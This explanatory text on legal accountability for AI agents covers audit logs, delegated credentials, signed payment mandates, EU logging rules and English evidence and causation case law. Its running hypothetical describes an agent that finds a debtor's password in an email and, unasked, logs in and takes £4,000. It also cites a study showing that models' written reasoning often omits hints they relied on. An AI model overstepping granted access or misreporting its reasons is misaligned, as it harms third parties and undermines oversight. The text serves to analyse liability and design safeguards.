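| The request was clear, but it was the manager's 200th that day | The firm is answerable for how it organised the work; the manager deserves less blame | Still answerable if their design produced the flood of requests |
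| The firm had blocked such logins, but the block didn't work | Largely released, unless the firm should have noticed the fault | Answerable if they were careless in building or testing the block |

The approval in the top row preserves accountability because the manager really decided what would happen. In the middle two rows, the manager's click mostly shifts the blame. The firm's log might record "approved" in all three cases, so the debtor would also need to know what the manager saw and how many other requests were waiting.

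## What must a record show to establish who is answerable?

A record must show who gave the agent its instruction, what they allowed it to do, what it did, and which people saw a warning or approved an action. It rarely has to show how the agent reached its decision, because most liability rules depend on what particular people did and knew.

The debtor in the invoice example needs to connect the transfer to the firm and identify a precaution the firm failed to take. An insurer that has paid the debtor will want to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so it also needs the software versions and default settings. A prosecutor needs to know what a person knew before the login. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain from the source data to the effect of an action,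 with an entry each time one agent hands work to another.

### Eight log entries for the overdue invoices

Suppose the firm asked only for payment, the agent chose to use the debtor's password, and the software kept this log.

| Time | Log entry | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Instruction from the office manager's account: "Recover the overdue invoices" | The firm set the goal but not the means | Whether the manager typed it, and what the manager hoped for |
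| 09:02 | Access: firm's mailbox and web browser; no blocked websites | What the agent could reach | Whether anyone at the firm thought about these settings |
| 09:03 | Model and application versions; "ask before login" off by default | Which software ran, and that the developers chose the setting | Whether they told the firm it could change the setting |
| 09:41 | Agent opens an old email containing the debtor's password | Where the password came from | Why the debtor had sent it |
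| 09:42 | Agent's stated reason: "Direct payment is faster than a reminder" | What the model wrote before it acted | Whether this was the real reason |
| 09:42 | Automatic warning sent to dashboard: "Possible unauthorised access" | The software detected the danger before the login | Whether anyone saw the warning |
| 09:43 | Agent logs in and transfers £4,000 to the firm | What the agent did, and when | Whether the debtor had agreed |
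| 14:10 | Manager opens the summary: "£4,000 recovered" | When the manager could first have learned of the payment | Whether the manager knew about the login |

If the entry about the default setting read "turned off by the office manager on 12 January", much of the responsibility would move from the developers to the firm.

The warning may be evidence that the firm was careless, but it would help a prosecutor only if the log also recorded who opened it.

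This log contains no approval for the login, but we can conclude that nobody approved it only if the software records every approval and refusal. If someone had approved it, the log would also need a copy of the request as it appeared on the screen, to show what they had approved.

### Credentials that name a human

An agent that works through its user's ordinary account can look exactly like the user to the websites it visits. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose giving the agent credentials of its own. Their design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. It uses three tokens, which are small signed files:

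1. The user logs in to an identity provider, which issues a token confirming who the user is.
2. The user registers the agent, which gets a token with its own identifier. This token can also describe the agent's abilities and limitations.
3. The user signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It sets out what the agent may do and when the permission expires, and it can include an address for checking whether the user has withdrawn permission and another for logging what the agent does.
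4. When the agent asks a service for access, the service checks the tokens and decides whether the request is within the limits.

The limits have to be precise enough for ordinary software to enforce. South and colleagues think a plain-language instruction is too ambiguous to rely on alone, since people may disagree about which emails are "private". They suggest a language model could turn the instruction into a formal list of permitted folders or websites, which the user would check before it took effect. A court could later compare that list with what the agent opened.

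These tokens would not have stopped the agent in the invoice example. It used the debtor's own password, so the login would have looked like the debtor's. The delegation token would show that the firm had never given the agent authority over that account. This would help the firm deny that it ordered the login, but would not show that the firm had supervised the agent properly.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of newer designs, describes systems in which an intermediary holds the credentials, checks each request and carries it out, so the agent never holds a password it could reuse. This arrangement could have prevented PocketOS's agent from finding its credential in an unrelated file.

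*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking an agent's authority against the same company record that governs human staff. Its system also reserves part of the spending limit before each transaction, so two agents can't both spend the last £500.

### Signed limits on payments

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, creates a more detailed record for purchases. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms supported its launch, including Mastercard and PayPal. The protocol uses "mandates", which are signed files setting out what an agent may buy and how it may pay. Under the specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, an agent could buy office chairs while its user was away as follows:

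1. The user asks for ten chairs costing no more than £1,500 in total. The agent drafts two "open" mandates containing these limits, one for the order and one for the payment.
2. A screen that doesn't rely on a language model shows the limits to the user, who signs them. The mandates contain the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent.
3. The agent chooses some chairs, and the shop sends back a signed order.
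4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for that order. They are linked to it by a hash, a digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed the order.
5. The shop checks the order against the user's limits, and the company providing the payment details checks the payment. Both must use conventional software for this, not a language model.
6. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts, which state whether they accepted or rejected the mandates.

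If the user is present, the user approves the final order instead of a set of limits.

Suppose the agent ordered a thousand chairs, exceeding a limit the user had signed. The shop's software should reject the order, and if it didn't, the mandates would show that the shop had missed the limit. But if the user had limited only the price of each chair, the mandates would show that the user's instruction allowed the order.

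The specification leaves out how long companies should keep these files and how they should resolve disputes. It also doesn't yet cover an agent that passes its mandate to another agent. AP2 would not have helped the debtor in the invoice example, because the agent took money from an account without buying anything.

### Who has to keep a log?

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act lists minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Logs from those systems must show when the system was used, which database was searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result.

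Article 19 requires developers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. These duties start on the same postponed dates as the Act's oversight rules, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. They would not normally apply to an agent that chases invoices.

The EU's Product Liability Directive gives developers a different incentive to keep records. Suppose a home assistant deletes a family's photographs, and only the developer can see its logs. If the family presents enough evidence to make their claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The Directive also tells courts to presume certain facts:

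| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer fails to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
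| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, but the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. According to the Directive's recitals, a product without legally required logging counts as breaking a safety rule under the second row, and a person claiming excessive difficulty doesn't have to explain how the AI system works.

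### When the defendant's carelessness caused the gap

English courts can also help a claimant whose evidence is missing because of the defendant. Thomas Keefe worked as a ship's cook for the Isle of Man Steam Packet Company for over 20 years. He sued the company after a test in 2004 showed that noise had damaged his hearing, but he died before the trial. The company had never measured the noise in its ships and had disposed of them before he sued. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), the Court of Appeal held that when a defendant's breach of duty has made proof difficult, a judge should treat the claimant's evidence "benevolently" and the defendant's "critically". His widow won £3,180, according to Manx Radio's *Steam Packet loses compensation battle*.

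Mandagere reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce would apply this principle to AI. A court might be benevolent to the injured person if a developer should have made its software record certain inputs but didn't, or if a professional should have written down why they trusted an AI's output but didn't.

A missing record is not always enough to establish who is answerable. Mr Mackenzie, an electrician, blamed his hearing loss on a Swansea aluminium factory where he had worked in the 1960s and 1970s. The factory's owner produced no noise surveys, but an expert was able to estimate the noise from a survey of a similar factory. The owner argued that it might have carried out surveys and lost them over the following fifty years (Garnham 2019, *Mackenzie v Alcoa Manufacturing (GB) Ltd*). Mr Justice Garnham sided with Mackenzie, but the Court of Appeal overturned his decision (Keoghs, *Lost in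 Time*, 2019).

Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving things 260 Court of Appeal judgment on adverse inferences* (2025) sets out what courts now consider, including how closely the breach of duty relates to the missing evidence and what other evidence exists. If a firm had a duty to keep its agent's log and switched it off, it would be in a position like the shipping company's. A firm would have a better defence if it deleted an old log under a sensible policy before it knew about the dispute.

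US federal courts apply a narrower rule to lost electronic records. A judge may tell a jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party should have preserved them for the lawsuit and intended to deprive the other side of them.

### When the cause is still unclear

Experiments can fill some gaps. Suppose the debtor argues that the firm should have told its agent not to use passwords it found. An expert could give the same agent the same mailbox and task 200 times without that instruction and 200 times with it. If the agent used the password 62 times without the instruction and only 4 times with it, the instruction would have prevented about 94% of these logins:

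(62 − 4) / 62 ≈ 0.94

A civil claimant only has to show that the instruction would probably have made a difference, so this would be strong evidence. But the expert needs the exact model, settings and emails from the day of the login. A log entry of "latest model" is of little use if the developer has since replaced that model.

Sometimes no experiment can identify the cause. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and others* (2002), a House of Lords case, workers had developed mesothelioma after exposure to asbestos in more than one job, and nobody could show scientifically which employer's asbestos had caused it. The judges held that it was enough for a worker to prove that an employer's breach had materially increased the risk.

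A similar problem could arise if three suppliers carelessly provided mislabelled scans for a diagnostic tool, the tool missed a patient's tumour, and no test could separate the effects of their data. The Taskforce thinks AI's opacity might lead a court to relax the usual test of causation, as in *Fairchild*. However, Lord Phillips later said in the UK Supreme Court that *Fairchild* was a "special rule" that the judges created because of unusual features of mesothelioma. According to Mills & Reeve, the Taskforce also thinks causation is no harder to prove for AI than in other cases.

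Even if a court extended *Fairchild*, the patient might not recover full damages from one supplier. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), several employers had exposed a man to asbestos, and he developed lung cancer. The trial judge made each defendant pay only in proportion to the risk it had added, and the Court of Appeal agreed. Parliament has made employers liable in full for mesothelioma, but not for lung cancer.

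If a missing log would have settled the question, proof was not scientifically impossible, and the claimant should rely on *Keefe* instead.

### From records to shares of fault

Mukherjee and Chang suggest organising the evidence in an "Operational Agency Graph". Each person, company and AI agent is a point, and arrows show how one influenced another. Each arrow is labelled with the type of influence, such as "user's prompt" or "design choice", and weighted heavy, moderate or light. The weight depends on how far the influence pushed the agent towards a harmful goal, how foreseeable the harm was, and how far the conduct fell below reasonable care. The graph traces responsibility through the AI agent to the people and companies that influenced it.

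One of their case studies is an accident in October 2023, in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise self-driving car. The car's software mistook the accident for a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Mukherjee and Chang regard the arrow from Cruise to its software as decisive. They note that Waymo's published safety protocol required its cars to brake to a full stop after a collision, and that Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles to correct the fault.

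The comparison with Waymo is useful evidence that a safer design was possible. The recall is weaker evidence of what Cruise should have foreseen, because it came after the accident. In *Roe*, the case about the contaminated anaesthetic, Lord Justice Denning warned against this sort of hindsight.

The graph also doesn't calculate anyone's share of the damages. It leaves factual causation to other methods, and its weights are not percentages. A jury dividing the loss would have to consider the driver who hit the pedestrian first, as well as Cruise. In the invoice example, a court that gave heavy weights to both the firm's grant of access and the developers' default setting would still have to decide whether to split the damages equally or assign, say, 60% to the developers.

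### Reasons, missing entries and private emails

A log can show that an agent read an email and then used the password in it, but it may not show why, and the agent's written explanation may be incomplete or wrong. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. When the models relied on a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, but the experiment is a good reason not to treat an agent's explanation as proof of why it acted.

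This matters less in a negligence case, where the debtor can argue that the firm should have blocked such logins whatever the agent's reason.

Defendants often control the most important records. Cruise faced a $1.5 million federal penalty for failing to fully report that its car had dragged a pedestrian. It also admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000.

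If each entry in a log includes a hash of the previous one, changes are easier to detect because altering an entry means the later hashes no longer match. But a company that controls the whole log can recalculate all the hashes, or leave something out from the start. Copies held by others are better protection. AP2, for example, gives signed files to several companies involved in a purchase. In the invoice example, the debtor's bank would have its own record of the transfer, but probably not of the instruction or the warning.

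Logging everything the agent does would also intrude on people's privacy, because the log would include other customers' emails, staff messages and the debtor's password. The log could instead identify each email without copying it, and should never contain the password. South and colleagues suggest credentials that reveal only the facts a service needs, and AP2 requires shopping agents to share only the parts of a mandate needed for each check.

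The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is much shorter than the time people have to sue. In England, a claimant usually has six years to bring a negligence claim, or three for a personal injury. Data protection law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. The firm could keep instructions, permissions, software versions and approvals for six years, and delete copies of emails much sooner. But it might then delete evidence it badly needs, such as an email in which the debtor wrote "use this password whenever we're late".
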